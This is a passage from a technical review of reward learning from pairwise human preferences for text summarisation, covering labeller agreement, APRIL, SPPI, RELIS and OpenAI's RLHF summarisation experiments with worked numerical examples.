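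Stiennon and colleagues, many of them from the same team, changed the process. They collected comparisons in large batches between rounds of model training, which left time to check them. During paid training, new labellers saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough could continue. Labellers wrote down what they thought each summary meant before reading the post, because ambiguities are harder to notice once they know what the post says. The researchers also answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest labellers.

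| Who agreed | On which pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller and researcher | Two summaries from a small model that imitated references | 77% |
| Two researchers | The same kind of pair | 73% |
| Two labellers | The reward model's training data | 72% |
| Two labellers | News summaries | 67% |
| Two researchers | Hardest pairs: two summaries from one trained policy | about 65% |
| Two researchers | Easiest pairs: a model's summary and the reference | about 80% |
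| Two researchers | Pairs they had discussed | about 95% |

The first two figures have margins of 2 and 4 points, so they don't show that labellers were more reliable than researchers. They also exclude comparisons where either person was indifferent, which probably raises agreement. The difference between the hardest and easiest pairs supports Gao and colleagues' finding without relying on ROUGE. The 95% figure suggests that many disagreements arise because one person has missed something, though people may also defer to a colleague in discussion.

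High agreement with researchers means that labellers had learned the researchers' standard, not that other readers share it. Under the new process, summaries made by simple copying did poorly on Reddit posts, whereas the earlier labellers had overwhelmingly preferred copied opening sentences to the references. Stiennon and colleagues had also filtered the posts for quality, so better references may explain part of this reversal.

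### How much does one comparison tell?

An agreement rate of 72% understates how good each answer is, because either person can be wrong. Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each labeller finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.72, which gives p ≈ 0.83

Under these assumptions, the majority of three labellers would be right 92% of the time and would agree with a single judge as skilled as each of them 78% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, close to the predicted 78%.

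A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information. If nothing is known about the pair beforehand and the answer is right with probability p, it carries

information = 1 + p × log₂ p + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This is about a third of a bit for p = 0.83. The noise formula gives 0.04 bits for the close pair about Thomas and 0.58 bits for the easy pair. But a reward model that already ranks television schedules below news will learn little from the easy pair, no matter how reliable the answer is.

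Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair of summaries so that they could cover more pairs. The reward model learned less from low-confidence labels than from confident ones, but leaving out the low-confidence labels made it less accurate. Excluding labellers with poor agreement did not help.

Language models used in place of people also disagree about which summary is better. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models judged the same 1,200 pairwise comparisons between summarisers. Their agreement was 0.29 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but they ranked the summarisers in broadly similar orders.

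### Which comparisons make the best training data?

It isn't obvious whether to train on easy pairs, which may produce reliable answers, or hard pairs, which may produce new information. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this with the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had released. Some pairs had answers from many labellers. For example, labellers split 11 to 11 on two summaries of a post about a road trip across the US, but voted 22 to 0 on two summaries of a post about dating a married man.

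Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: pairs with the highest agreement, pairs with the lowest, a mixture that matched the range of agreement in the original data, and a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons. The mixture produced the most accurate model, and the low-agreement pairs produced by far the worst. The low-agreement result is unsurprising, because the winner of a pair that splits people 11–11 is arbitrary. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that the mixture beat the high-agreement pairs because a model trained only on obvious cases learns superficial signs of quality. But the test comparisons were a random sample, so they resembled the mixture more than either extreme, and this may explain some of the mixture's advantage.

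They also compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries on four qualities. The table gives rank correlations (Kendall's, on the same scale as Spearman's) for the most accurate version of each model.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Faithfulness | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| High agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
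| Mixture | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The model that best predicted people's choices was much worse at ranking summaries by faithfulness than the one trained on high-agreement pairs. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed this. But some of the differences may be due to chance. Gooding and Mansoor note that the random set had nearly the same range of agreement as the mixture, yet its faithfulness correlation was twice as high.

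Finally, they used each reward model to train a small summariser. The mixture again did best and the low-agreement set worst, but they measured these summaries only with ROUGE, so we don't know whether readers would notice the difference.

### Do the choices fit a single scale?

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that one score per summary can explain every choice. Researchers can test this assumption because it implies that odds multiply. If people choose A over B by 2 to 1, and B over C by 3 to 1, they should choose A over C by 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. This rule follows from Luce's choice axiom (1959), which holds that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available.

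Near-copies are a well-known exception. People compare them on the few details that differ, so the better one wins more often than its score implies. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found this effect in 1.8 million votes on chatbot answers. Reward models for summaries often learn from pairs written by the same policy, which may also be near-copies, so the team ran a similar test on the comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues. They gave each kind of pair a multiplier, k:

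log-odds that a labeller prefers A = k × (score of A − score of B)

The value of k was set to 1 for pairs of one human-written and one model-written summary. Across 177,467 comparisons, k was estimated at 1.17 (95% interval 1.08 to 1.24) for two summaries from the same policy. At a score gap of 1, this difference in k would raise the chance of choosing the better summary from 73% to 76%.

Further checks did not support this result. k was 1.02 in the training portion of the data alone and 1.08 in the validation portion, and both intervals included 1. Among pairs of model-written summaries, choices became less decisive as the summaries became more similar in meaning, the opposite of the pattern for chatbots. When Bakshi and colleagues simulated choices with a known k, their estimates were off by up to half the size of the effect. They call the test inconclusive. The data therefore neither confirm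 the formula nor give a firm reason to replace it.

### When readers want different things

Even if the formula fits the pooled choices, pooling hides which labeller made each choice. Ziegler and colleagues point out that a labeller may know which summary is accurate, which is grammatical and which covers the main points, but still struggle to pick the best when each has a different fault. Stiennon and colleagues' instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance, starting with whether the summary represents the post well, but gave no fixed rule for weighing one against another.

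Suppose summary A covers more of the source and summary B is shorter. For the 70% of readers who want coverage, A scores 2 points higher. For the 30% who want brevity, B scores 2 points higher. Each reader then picks their preferred summary 88% of the time, so A wins 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12 ≈ 65% of the comparisons. A single score represents this as a gap of 0.63 in A's favour, the same gap as if every reader mildly preferred A. Training pushes the policy towards A in both cases, but when readers are split, 30% of them get a summary they would reject 88% of the time.

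When readers disagree about which of two texts is better, reward models often don't give the texts similar scores, so developers may get no warning of the disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) studied comparisons of language-model responses, not summaries specifically. It found that reward models predicted score gaps as large for pairs that divided people as for pairs on which they agreed, even after training on every person's answer.

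One alternative is to fit several rewards. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) describes separate reward models for the five most active labellers in the Reddit data, and separate rewards for accuracy, coverage and coherence. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) divides the labellers into a majority and a minority that supplies about 30% of the training comparisons. Learning an individual's taste from scratch is slow, however. If each comparison takes 43 seconds and provides a third of a bit of information, ten comparisons would take a reader about seven minutes and provide only three or four bits.

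## How did pairwise preferences improve multi-document summaries?

Ten comparisons supply little information, so an interactive summariser needs well-chosen questions and must make full use of each answer. Gao and colleagues designed APRIL (Active Preference-based ReInforcement Learning) to do this. One reader compares some summaries of a document cluster, and APRIL learns a ranking from the answers, then trains an input-specific policy to find a summary that ranks highly. On one news collection, ten simulated comparisons closed about an eighth of the gap between summaries made without feedback and summaries made with the true score as the reward, and a hundred closed more than a quarter. Very small tests with real readers also suggested that feedback improved the summaries.

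### SPPI: one update per answer

The main competing method to APRIL was SPPI (Structured Prediction from Partial Information). The information is partial because users judge outputs but don't supply a correct one. Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues tested SPPI on machine translation and on marking noun phrases in sentences (*Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback*, 2016).

SPPI gives every possible output a score, which is a weighted sum of its features. Each round has three steps:

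1. The program draws two outputs, A and B, with probability proportional to exp(score of A − score of B).
2. The user chooses the better one.
3. The program changes the weights by one small step and discards the answer.

The first step tends to pair a high-scoring output with a low-scoring one. Suppose a cluster has only three possible summaries, with scores 2, 1 and 0. Ignoring draws that pick the same summary twice, SPPI compares the best with the worst 55% of the time and the best with the second best only 23% of the time. Gao and colleagues argue that such comparisons quickly separate good summaries from bad ones but are poor at finding the best among the good.

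Their second criticism is that SPPI uses each answer for only one step. In Sokolov and colleagues' formula for binary feedback, that step is zero whenever the user agrees that A is better, so only disagreements change the weights.

SPPI needed about 115,000 rounds of simulated feedback to reach its best result in the translation experiment, and 4.7 million in the noun-phrase experiment. Readers took 43 seconds to compare two news summaries, and at that rate 115,000 comparisons would take nearly 1,400 hours. SPPI was still the fastest of the three methods in the paper. A method that learned from numerical scores needed 370,000 rounds for translation.

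Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, extended SPPI to neural translation models, which choose one word at a time. Drawing every word of output B from a reversed ranking produced translations that were neither fluent nor related to the source, so the researchers reversed the ranking at only one random position and drew the other words normally.

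Collecting thousands of answers may be practical for a translation system, because many users can share the work and the system can apply what it learns to new texts. An input-specific summariser relies on one reader for all the answers and uses them to summarise only one cluster of documents.

### How APRIL works

APRIL instead ranks each possible summary of a cluster by how many of the others it would beat if a reader compared them all. A policy that maximises the expected number of wins will therefore produce the top-ranked summary. This lets APRIL separate learning the ranking, which needs a reader, from searching for a highly ranked summary, which needs only computing time. SPPI can update its policy only as often as the reader answers, whereas APRIL can score thousands of training summaries with a ranking learned from ten answers.

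Before the reader gives any preferences, the program builds 5,000 candidate summaries of the document cluster, each up to 100 words long, by choosing sentences at random. It represents each candidate as 200 numbers indicating which of the cluster's most common word pairs the candidate contains.

The reader then starts comparing. After the first round, each pair consists of the newer summary from the previous round and one that the reader has not seen. Ten rounds therefore mean reading 11 summaries, against 20 with SPPI. The program picks the unseen summary that is least similar to the other one:

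dissimilarity = 1 − cosine similarity of the two summaries' lists of numbers

If two summaries each contain 20 of the common word pairs and share five of them, their cosine similarity is 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25 and their dissimilarity is 0.75.

Besides dissimilarity, Gao and colleagues tried choosing summaries with a large gap in estimated score, summaries that resemble many other candidates, and summaries whose quality was most uncertain. They tested 56 weighted mixtures of the four rules on DUC'01, and dissimilarity alone did almost as well as the best mixture. After 100 simulated comparisons, the learned scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.32 with the true ones, compared with 0.29 with SPPI's rule and below 0.25 with randomly chosen pairs. Dissimilar summaries are more likely to differ in quality, which makes the reader's answers more reliable. They also let the program learn about a wider range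 of candidates.

The program fits a Bradley–Terry model to the answers, in which a summary's score is a weighted sum of its 200 numbers. It then mixes this learned score with a prior, a score available before the reader has answered anything:

final score = 0.5 × prior + 0.5 × learned score

The prior is a hand-made formula, published by Ryang and Abekawa in 2012, that rewards coverage and penalises repetition. Suppose it scores two summaries 6 and 4, while the scores learned from the reader's answers are 3 and 7. Averaging the two sets gives final scores of 4.5 and 5.5, so the reader's answers reverse the order.

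Ten answers are far too few to determine 200 weights, so the prior is essential. *APRIL* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2018), the earlier conference version of this work, tested leaving it out. Without the prior, none of the four methods of choosing pairs ranked summaries better after ten comparisons than the prior did alone.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning trains a policy on 3,000 summaries, with the learned rank as the reward. One version of APRIL uses NeuralTD, and reusing the 5,000 candidates as training summaries cut its running time from about ten minutes to two minutes. A simpler version replaces NeuralTD's neural network with a weighted sum and takes about 30 seconds.

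### Results with simulated readers

Gao and colleagues simulated readers with the noise formula from their study of 12 people. The table gives average ROUGE-1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1, with the NeuralTD version of APRIL.

| Comparisons | DUC'01, SPPI | DUC'01, APRIL | DUC'04, SPPI | DUC'04, APRIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.323 | 0.325 | 0.372 | 0.373 |
| 10 | 0.323 | 0.339 | 0.373 | 0.388 |
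| 50 | 0.325 | 0.345 | 0.376 | 0.396 |
| 100 | 0.325 | 0.357 | 0.381 | 0.407 |
| True score as the reward | – | 0.452 | – | 0.492 |

The last row shows what the same search finds when its reward is perfect. The share of the gap that ten comparisons closed on DUC'04 is

(0.388 − 0.373) ÷ (0.492 − 0.373) = 0.015 ÷ 0.119 ≈ 13%

With 100 comparisons, the preferences closed about 29% of the gap to a perfect reward (0.034 ÷ 0.119). The shares were slightly lower on DUC'01 (11% and 25%) and lower still on DUC'02 (8% and 18%).

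The first ten comparisons on DUC'04 raised ROUGE-1 by 0.015, and the next 90 together added 0.019. Few people are likely to make all 100, because the last 90 would take more than an hour.

A better search helped little when there were few comparisons, because errors in the ranking limited the result. After ten comparisons on DUC'04, the version with the better search, NeuralTD, scored 0.388 and the simpler version 0.384. After 100, the scores were 0.407 and 0.391.

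These experiments are partly circular, because the simulated readers preferred summaries with higher ROUGE scores, and the experiments then measured success by ROUGE against the same references. The results show that APRIL can recover a known preference from noisy answers, but not that any actual reader has that preference.

### Results with real readers

Seven people then used the simpler version of APRIL on three clusters, about the removal of Checkpoint Charlie, the impeachment of President Clinton, and John Lennon. They compared ten pairs of summaries per cluster, then chose between a summary based on their answers and one based on the prior alone.

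| Cluster | Readers who preferred the interactive summary | Average change in ROUGE-based quality (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint Charlie | 6 of 7 (86%) | +1.65 |
| Clinton | 5 of 7 (71%) | +1.08 |
| Lennon | 4 of 7 (57%) | −0.75 |

Readers favoured the interactive summary in 15 of the 21 judgements. If they had chosen at random, a result at least this favourable would have occurred about 4% of the time. A 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 50% to 86%, so the data are compatible with anything from no benefit to a large one. This interval is too narrow because it assumes the judgements were independent, when they came from only seven people and three clusters. The results differed considerably between clusters, so three other clusters could have produced a quite different total.

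To compare APRIL with SPPI, Gao and colleagues had two more people each answer ten SPPI questions on every cluster. They paired the six resulting summaries with six from APRIL and asked seven people to judge them. The judges preferred APRIL's summary 50% of the time for Checkpoint Charlie, 82% for Clinton and 75% for Lennon. On a five-point scale, they rated APRIL's summaries 3.4, 4.0 and 3.7 on average, and SPPI's 3.2, 2.5 and 2.3.

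Seven judges and two pairs make 14 judgements per cluster, but no whole number out of 14 gives 82% or 75%, so it is unclear how many judgements these percentages are based on. The judges also rated summaries built from particular people's answers, and the SPPI summaries were never built from the judges' own. The test therefore measures whether APRIL's summaries are better in general, and provides little evidence of how well APRIL adapts to an individual.

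Gao and colleagues compared the real preference rates with the noise formula's predictions. The correlations were 0.95 in the first test and 0.97 in the second, which they take as confirmation of the formula. But each correlation is based on only three data points, and neither is statistically significant (p = 0.197 and p = 0.145).

### Did the 2018 version need more comparisons?

The conference version of APRIL chose from 10,000 candidates the summaries whose quality was most uncertain, and used only the simpler kind of reinforcement learning. Its performance depended heavily on the simulated reader's reliability. With a reader who never erred, ROUGE-1 on DUC'04 rose from 0.372 to 0.410 after ten comparisons and 0.415 after 100. With the noisiest reader, it rose to 0.388 after ten comparisons and 0.391 after 100.

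Gao and colleagues reported in 2018 that ten comparisons significantly improved the summaries, even with the noisiest reader. The 2019 paper on RELIS, by a team that included all three, said the same work needed at least 50 pairs for a significant improvement, but the published table supports the 2018 claim. The 2019 version's advantage appears later in the process. After 100 comparisons, it reached 0.407, compared with 0.391 for the 2018 version with its noisiest reader. Part of this difference may come from the readers, because the 2019 noise formula produces fewer errors when converted to the same scale.

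In the 2018 paper's human evaluation, all seven judges preferred APRIL's summary to SPPI's on all three topics. However, both systems had learned from a simulated reader instead of people. Unlike real readers, it made no mistakes, and its answers came from the reference summaries. The judges therefore confirmed that APRIL makes better use of ten perfect answers.

### RELIS: a reward learned from ROUGE

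Almost anyone would share some of the preferences APRIL learns from a reader, such as preferring a summary of the main events to one full of minor details. RELIS learns such preferences in advance by training its reward model on other document clusters that have reference summaries.

To train RELIS, Gao and colleagues generated 3,000 random summaries for each training cluster and scored them with ROUGE-1 plus twice ROUGE-2. They drew 100,000 pairs and fitted a linear Bradley–Terry model, counting the summary with the higher score as the winner. The reward model was much worse with only 10,000 pairs. People would need about 1,200 hours to make 100,000 comparisons at 43 seconds each, while ROUGE takes almost no time once the references exist. RELIS is therefore evidence for learning a reward before a policy, but not evidence about human preferences.

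The theorem behind RELIS limits how much rank a summary can lose through errors in the reward model and the policy. Suppose a cluster has 1,000 possible summaries, and the best has rank 1,000. If the policy's expected rank under the reward model is within 20 of the best, it is at least 980. If the reward model also never misplaces a summary by more than 50 ranks, the policy's expected true rank is at least 930.

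The experiments don't report the largest ranking error, which is the number that the theorem needs. They report Spearman correlations with the true ranking, which describe typical errors:

| Reward | DUC'01 | DUC'02 | DUC'04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAPER, an older hand-made formula | 0.316 | 0.301 | 0.372 |
| Similarity of word frequencies in summary and sources | 0.549 | 0.525 | 0.570 |
| RELIS | 0.601 | 0.560 | 0.617 |

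RELIS ranked summaries best, but comparing word frequencies did almost as well without any learning. That comparison was also one of the features in RELIS, so the learned weights added only a few hundredths to its ranking score.

RELIS had a ROUGE-1 score of 0.347 on DUC'01, 0.371 on DUC'02 and 0.393 on DUC'04. The simpler version of APRIL, which uses a similar search, scored 0.349, 0.368 and 0.391 after 100 comparisons. The scores come from separate experiments with different settings, so small differences mean little. Still, a reward learned from other clusters seems to have helped about as much as 100 comparisons by a simulated reader. This suggests that interactive systems should start from such a reward and use the reader's answers to learn that reader's particular preferences, a combination Gao and colleagues also propose.

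Training RELIS took 2 seconds per cluster, compared with 810 for SRSum, a neural summariser that learns how sentences relate to each other. RELIS took longer to summarise a new cluster, 34 seconds against 7, because it has to train a new policy each time. Its overall time advantage therefore disappears after about 30 new clusters for each training cluster. Gao and colleagues describe the two systems as performing on par, which fits their nearly equal ROUGE-1 scores on DUC'04, but SRSum was ahead by 0.013 on DUC'01 and 0.018 on DUC'02.

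A general policy trained directly on the true ROUGE-based score took 1,560 seconds per cluster and reached 0.336 on DUC'04, well below RELIS. A few dozen training clusters were apparently enough to learn how to score summaries, but too few to learn a general policy for writing them.

### Asking only about the best candidates

Simpson, Gao and Gurevych (2019), in *Interactive Text Ranking with Bayesian Optimisation*, questioned whether an interactive system should learn the whole ranking. A reader sees only the final summary, so the order of the bad candidates doesn't matter as long as they rank below the good ones.

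They tested this idea on DUC'01 by giving the search the true scores, then setting the scores of the worst candidates to the same low value. The final summaries improved as more candidates received that value, up to about 90% of them. Giving poor summaries precise rewards therefore made the results slightly worse.

The 2018 version of APRIL asked many questions about such candidates because it treated a summary as uncertain if its estimated chance of being good was near 50%. The estimate can be near 50% because the program has no information about the summary, or because many comparisons have shown that the summary is mediocre. More questions help only in the first case, but a single score per summary cannot distinguish the two cases.

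Simpson and colleagues replaced the linear model with a Gaussian process, which gives every candidate both an estimated score and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. In each round, the reader compares the current best candidate with the one that has the highest expected improvement:

expected improvement = s × (z × Φ(z) + φ(z)), with z = (candidate's estimated score − best estimated score) ÷ s

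Here s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. Suppose one candidate is 1 point behind the best with s = 2, and another is 0.2 points behind with s = 0.2. The first has z = −0.5 and an expected improvement of about 0.40. The second has z = −1 and an expected improvement of about 0.02. The rule selects the first because it could be much better than the current best, while the second could be only slightly better.

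In 2018, APRIL mixed in the prior only after the last answer. The Gaussian process instead starts from the prior, which therefore guides even the first question. With 20 comparisons and the expected-improvement rule, starting from the prior raised a measure of the quality of the top 1% of the ranking from 0.683 to 0.702 on DUC'04.

The table gives the ROUGE-1 scores of the final summaries. The prior was SUPERT, which scores a summary by its similarity to important sentences from the sources.

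| Comparisons | Method | DUC'01 | DUC'04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Prior alone | 0.324 | 0.375 |
| 20 | Linear model with the 2018 rule | 0.335 | 0.390 |
| 20 | Gaussian process, random pairs | 0.324 | 0.383 |
| 20 | Gaussian process, expected improvement | 0.355 | 0.419 |
| 100 | Linear model with the 2018 rule | 0.337 | 0.377 |
| 100 | Gaussian process, expected improvement | 0.370 | 0.422 |

On DUC'04, 20 well-chosen comparisons closed about 40% of the gap to 0.484, the score the 2018 search reached with the true reward. Random pairs helped much less with the same Gaussian process, so most of the gain came from choosing which summaries to compare. The rows for 20 and 100 comparisons can't be compared directly, because the experiments with 100 represented summaries by neural encodings instead of word pairs.

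The expected-improvement rule produced the best summaries but ranked the full set of candidates less accurately. After 20 comparisons on DUC'04, its scores had a correlation of 0.41 with the true scores, compared with 0.48 for the linear model using random pairs. Correlations over all candidates, like those for APRIL and RELIS, are therefore an imperfect guide to how useful a reward will be.

The readers were simulated here too, and they chose the better summary 66% of the time. Their choices were generated with the same kind of noise formula as in the 2019 APRIL experiments, but with a divisor of 1 instead of 2.14, so at a quality gap of 1 they would be right 73% of the time instead of 61%. This difference makes the apparent advantage over the 2019 version of APRIL hard to interpret, and Simpson and colleagues did not compare their rule with dissimilarity, which that version used. They also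 note that real users may make systematic errors, while the formula produces only random ones.

### Reusing earlier training data

In *Make The Most of Prior Data*, Nguyen, Nghiem and colleagues (2022) asked whether a system would need fewer comparisons if it reused documents from its earlier training. They worked with single documents (US bills, Reddit posts and Japanese news) rather than clusters. Their extractive summariser used one general policy for all documents and updated it with each answer, rather than starting again for every input.

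In each interaction, the summariser produces two summaries of a new document and a simulated reader picks one. This choice updates the reward model, which then provides the reward for training the policy. For every new document, Nguyen and colleagues added one old document to this training and compared three ways of choosing it: at random, by similarity to the new document, or by lowest reward for its current summary.

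Training with random old documents made the summariser worse than using none, but both selective methods helped. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that random documents differ too much from the new ones and so pull the training in the wrong direction. On Reddit posts, ROUGE-1 after 64 interactions was 0.286 with similar old documents and 0.260 without old data. On US bills, it was 0.303 with similar old documents and 0.294 without old data after 96 interactions. When only four new documents were available, training without old data eventually damaged the summariser, while either selective method improved it after four interactions.

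The reward model needed few human judgements because it learned mostly from pairs where the better summary was already known. It encodes the document and the summary as two points and gives a higher reward the closer they are. It was trained to place a document's own summary closer to it than a summary of another document, and a long summary closer than a short one. A program can generate both kinds of pair. Only a third kind, which compares a human-written summary with a machine-written one, required human work. The length rule rests on evidence that people find longer summaries clearer and more informative, but it builds a preference for length into the reward even for readers who don't share it.

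The simulated readers chose the summary with the higher ROUGE score, except that 10% of their answers were random. Such readers are easier to learn from than those in the 2019 APRIL experiments, whose errors were concentrated on pairs with close scores. The method was also slow, requiring about three minutes of training per interaction on Reddit posts. Nguyen and colleagues suggest running the training while the reader looks at the next pair, but if comparing two summaries takes 43 seconds, as it did for news, the reader would still spend most of the session waiting.

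## What did large collections of human comparisons add?

APRIL and its successors were designed to learn as much as possible from a few answers from one reader. Two teams at OpenAI instead paid labellers for tens of thousands of comparisons and trained general policies on them. The first team's summariser mostly copied sentences from the source, while the second team's summariser wrote abstractive summaries of Reddit posts, and labellers usually preferred these to the reference summaries. Later researchers simplified the training or replaced the labellers with a language model.

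### 60,000 labels and a policy that copied

Ziegler and colleagues began with GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. They placed "TL;DR:" after a Reddit post or news article and let the model continue for up to 75 tokens. Labellers chose the best of four continuations, and the team fitted a reward model with a four-way version of the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability that a labeller chooses A = exp(r(A)) ÷ (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C)) + exp(r(D)))

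If A scores 1 and the other three score 0, the formula predicts that a labeller will choose A 48% of the time.

A policy's writing changes during training, so a reward model fitted only to GPT-2's first attempts would soon have to score unfamiliar text. The team therefore collected labels online, with labellers judging the policy's latest summaries during training, and refitted the reward model 19 times. For comparison, they trained another policy offline, using 60,000 labels only on GPT-2's original output. Labellers preferred the online policy's summaries to the offline policy's for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles.

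The online policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news, although nothing in its design favoured copying. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 sometimes copied by chance and that labellers rewarded the copied sentences because they were accurate. The table compares this policy with three alternatives. The researchers themselves checked 30 summaries from each system on each collection for accuracy.

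| Training | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news | Labellers preferred the copying policy, Reddit | Labellers preferred the copying policy, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only (the copying policy) | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 | – | – |
| References, then preferences | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 80% | 74% |
| References only | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 97% | 80% |
| None | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 96% | 91% |

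The systems trained on reference summaries wrote more of their own sentences, but often made mistakes in them by swapping names or merging sentences that didn't belong together. Copying was a reasonable way to avoid these errors, but it removed most of the task of writing a summary.

The copying policy opened 28% of its Reddit summaries with the post's first three words, but did so only 0.2% of the time when the post began with a word such as "hi" or "okay". GPT-2 also skipped these openings before any fine-tuning, so the reward model may not have caused this behaviour.

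Labellers still slightly preferred the source's first three sentences to the policy's summary, choosing them for 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles. More labels did not reliably help either. The policy trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 15,000 on 79% of Reddit posts, but lost to one trained with 30,000 on 60%. Ziegler and colleagues attributed some of this to noise, since two training runs with identical settings can end up quite different.

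### From comparisons to a reward model

Stiennon and colleagues used larger models, trained their labellers more carefully and collected comparisons in batches. They also started from a supervised model, one already trained to imitate reference summaries. To train it, they filtered the Reddit collection to 123,169 posts with reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. About two thirds of these posts were about relationships.

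The team then collected 64,832 comparisons between two summaries of the same post. In about 28,000 of them, one summary was the reference. About 15,000 included a summary from a policy trained with an earlier reward model. The final reward model's training data therefore included the kind of text that a trained policy produces, which was the purpose of online collection in the earlier project.

The reward model started from the supervised model, and training minimised the Bradley–Terry loss:

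loss = average over comparisons of −ln σ(r(post, preferred summary) − r(post, other summary))

Here σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z)). Stiennon and colleagues could adjust the whole language model, whereas Böhm and colleagues trained only a small network on top of BERT.

The extra comparisons improved the reward model modestly. When the team trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, each doubling of the data raised accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, or a little over three points across the whole range. Doubling the size of the model raised accuracy by about 1.8 points.

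The reward model was sensitive to small changes in meaning. Labellers made minimal edits to improve some summaries. The larger reward model scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, and other labellers preferred it 84% of the time. In one summary, replacing "a guy" with "my ex" raised the score by 0.69. A gap of that size between two summaries corresponds to a 67% chance that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring one.

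### Training with a penalty for drift

The next step was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes summaries of a batch of posts, and the reward model scores them. A separate network, the value function, predicts the reward from the text written so far. Training makes a summary's tokens more likely if it scores higher than predicted and less likely if it scores lower. PPO limits how much one update can change these probabilities. Each run used a million summaries and could include posts without a good reference summary, because the reward model doesn't need one.

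The policy's full reward was

R = r(post, summary) − β × ln(p ÷ q)

where p is the probability that the policy being trained gives to the summary, q is the probability that the original supervised model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05.

Suppose the reward model scores a summary 2.0, and the policy is 1.2 million times as likely to write it as the supervised model was. The natural logarithm of 1.2 million is about 14, so the penalty is 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 and the full reward is 2.0 − 0.7 = 1.3. Suppose a second summary scores only 1.5, but the policy is 7.4 times as likely to write it as the supervised model was. The logarithm is about 2, so the penalty is 0.1 and the full reward is 1.4. Training therefore favours the second summary despite its lower score.

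A logarithm of 14 is realistic. The average of ln(p ÷ q) over a policy's own summaries is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it reached 14.0 for the final policy with 6.7 billion parameters and 18.0 for the one with 1.3 billion. A logarithm of 14 corresponds to a ratio of 1.2 million, which over a 48-token summary makes each token only about a third more likely on average.

The penalty discourages the policy from settling on a single way of writing, and it keeps summaries close to those the reward model was trained on. When the team weakened the penalty too far in tests with an earlier reward model, that model's scores kept rising while labellers liked the summaries less.

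### What labellers thought of the Reddit summaries

In OpenAI's own paper on the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy reached about 70%.

Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 on four qualities:

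- Coverage: a summary that left out at least one important piece of information got about 4.
- Accuracy: any claim that was not in the post, however small, limited the rating to 5.
- Coherence: how easy the summary was to understand on its own, with less weight on grammar.
- Overall quality: how well the summary represented the post, including anything else the labeller thought important.

The policies trained on preferences had higher average ratings than the supervised models on all four measures. Coverage improved most, while coherence had less room to improve because every model already scored highly on it. Across models, coverage correlated closely with overall quality, which suggests that labellers cared a lot about coverage, although better models may have improved on both.

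The share of summaries with a perfect overall rating shows the size of the gain:

| Summaries | Rated 7 out of 7 overall |
|---|---|
| 6.7-billion-parameter policy trained on preferences | 45% |
| 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model | 20% |
| Reference summaries | 23% |

More than half of the policy's summaries still fell short of a perfect rating, and some were inaccurate. The references also set a fairly low standard, since Reddit users had written them quickly for their own posts. Beating them 70% of the time doesn't mean the policy wrote better summaries than a careful person would.

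Copying does not explain these results. In the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries, 46% of word pairs also occurred in the post in the same order, compared with 49% for the supervised model of the same size. Starting from a supervised model probably helped limit copying, since Ziegler and colleagues had found much less of it when they trained on reference summaries first. The new labellers' stricter standards may also have contributed.

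The experiment doesn't show that comparisons were the best use of the labellers' time. The labellers spent thousands of hours on the training data, and could instead have written high-quality summaries for a supervised model to imitate. Stiennon and colleagues did not test this alternative because of its cost.

### How much of the gain came from length?

Labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and OpenAI reports that the policies converged to the maximum length allowed. A longer summary can cover more of the post, so a policy could win comparisons just by using all the space available.

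To separate the effect of length from that of other qualities, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted the winner of each comparison from the systems that wrote the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting this logarithm to zero gives the predicted result for two summaries of equal length.

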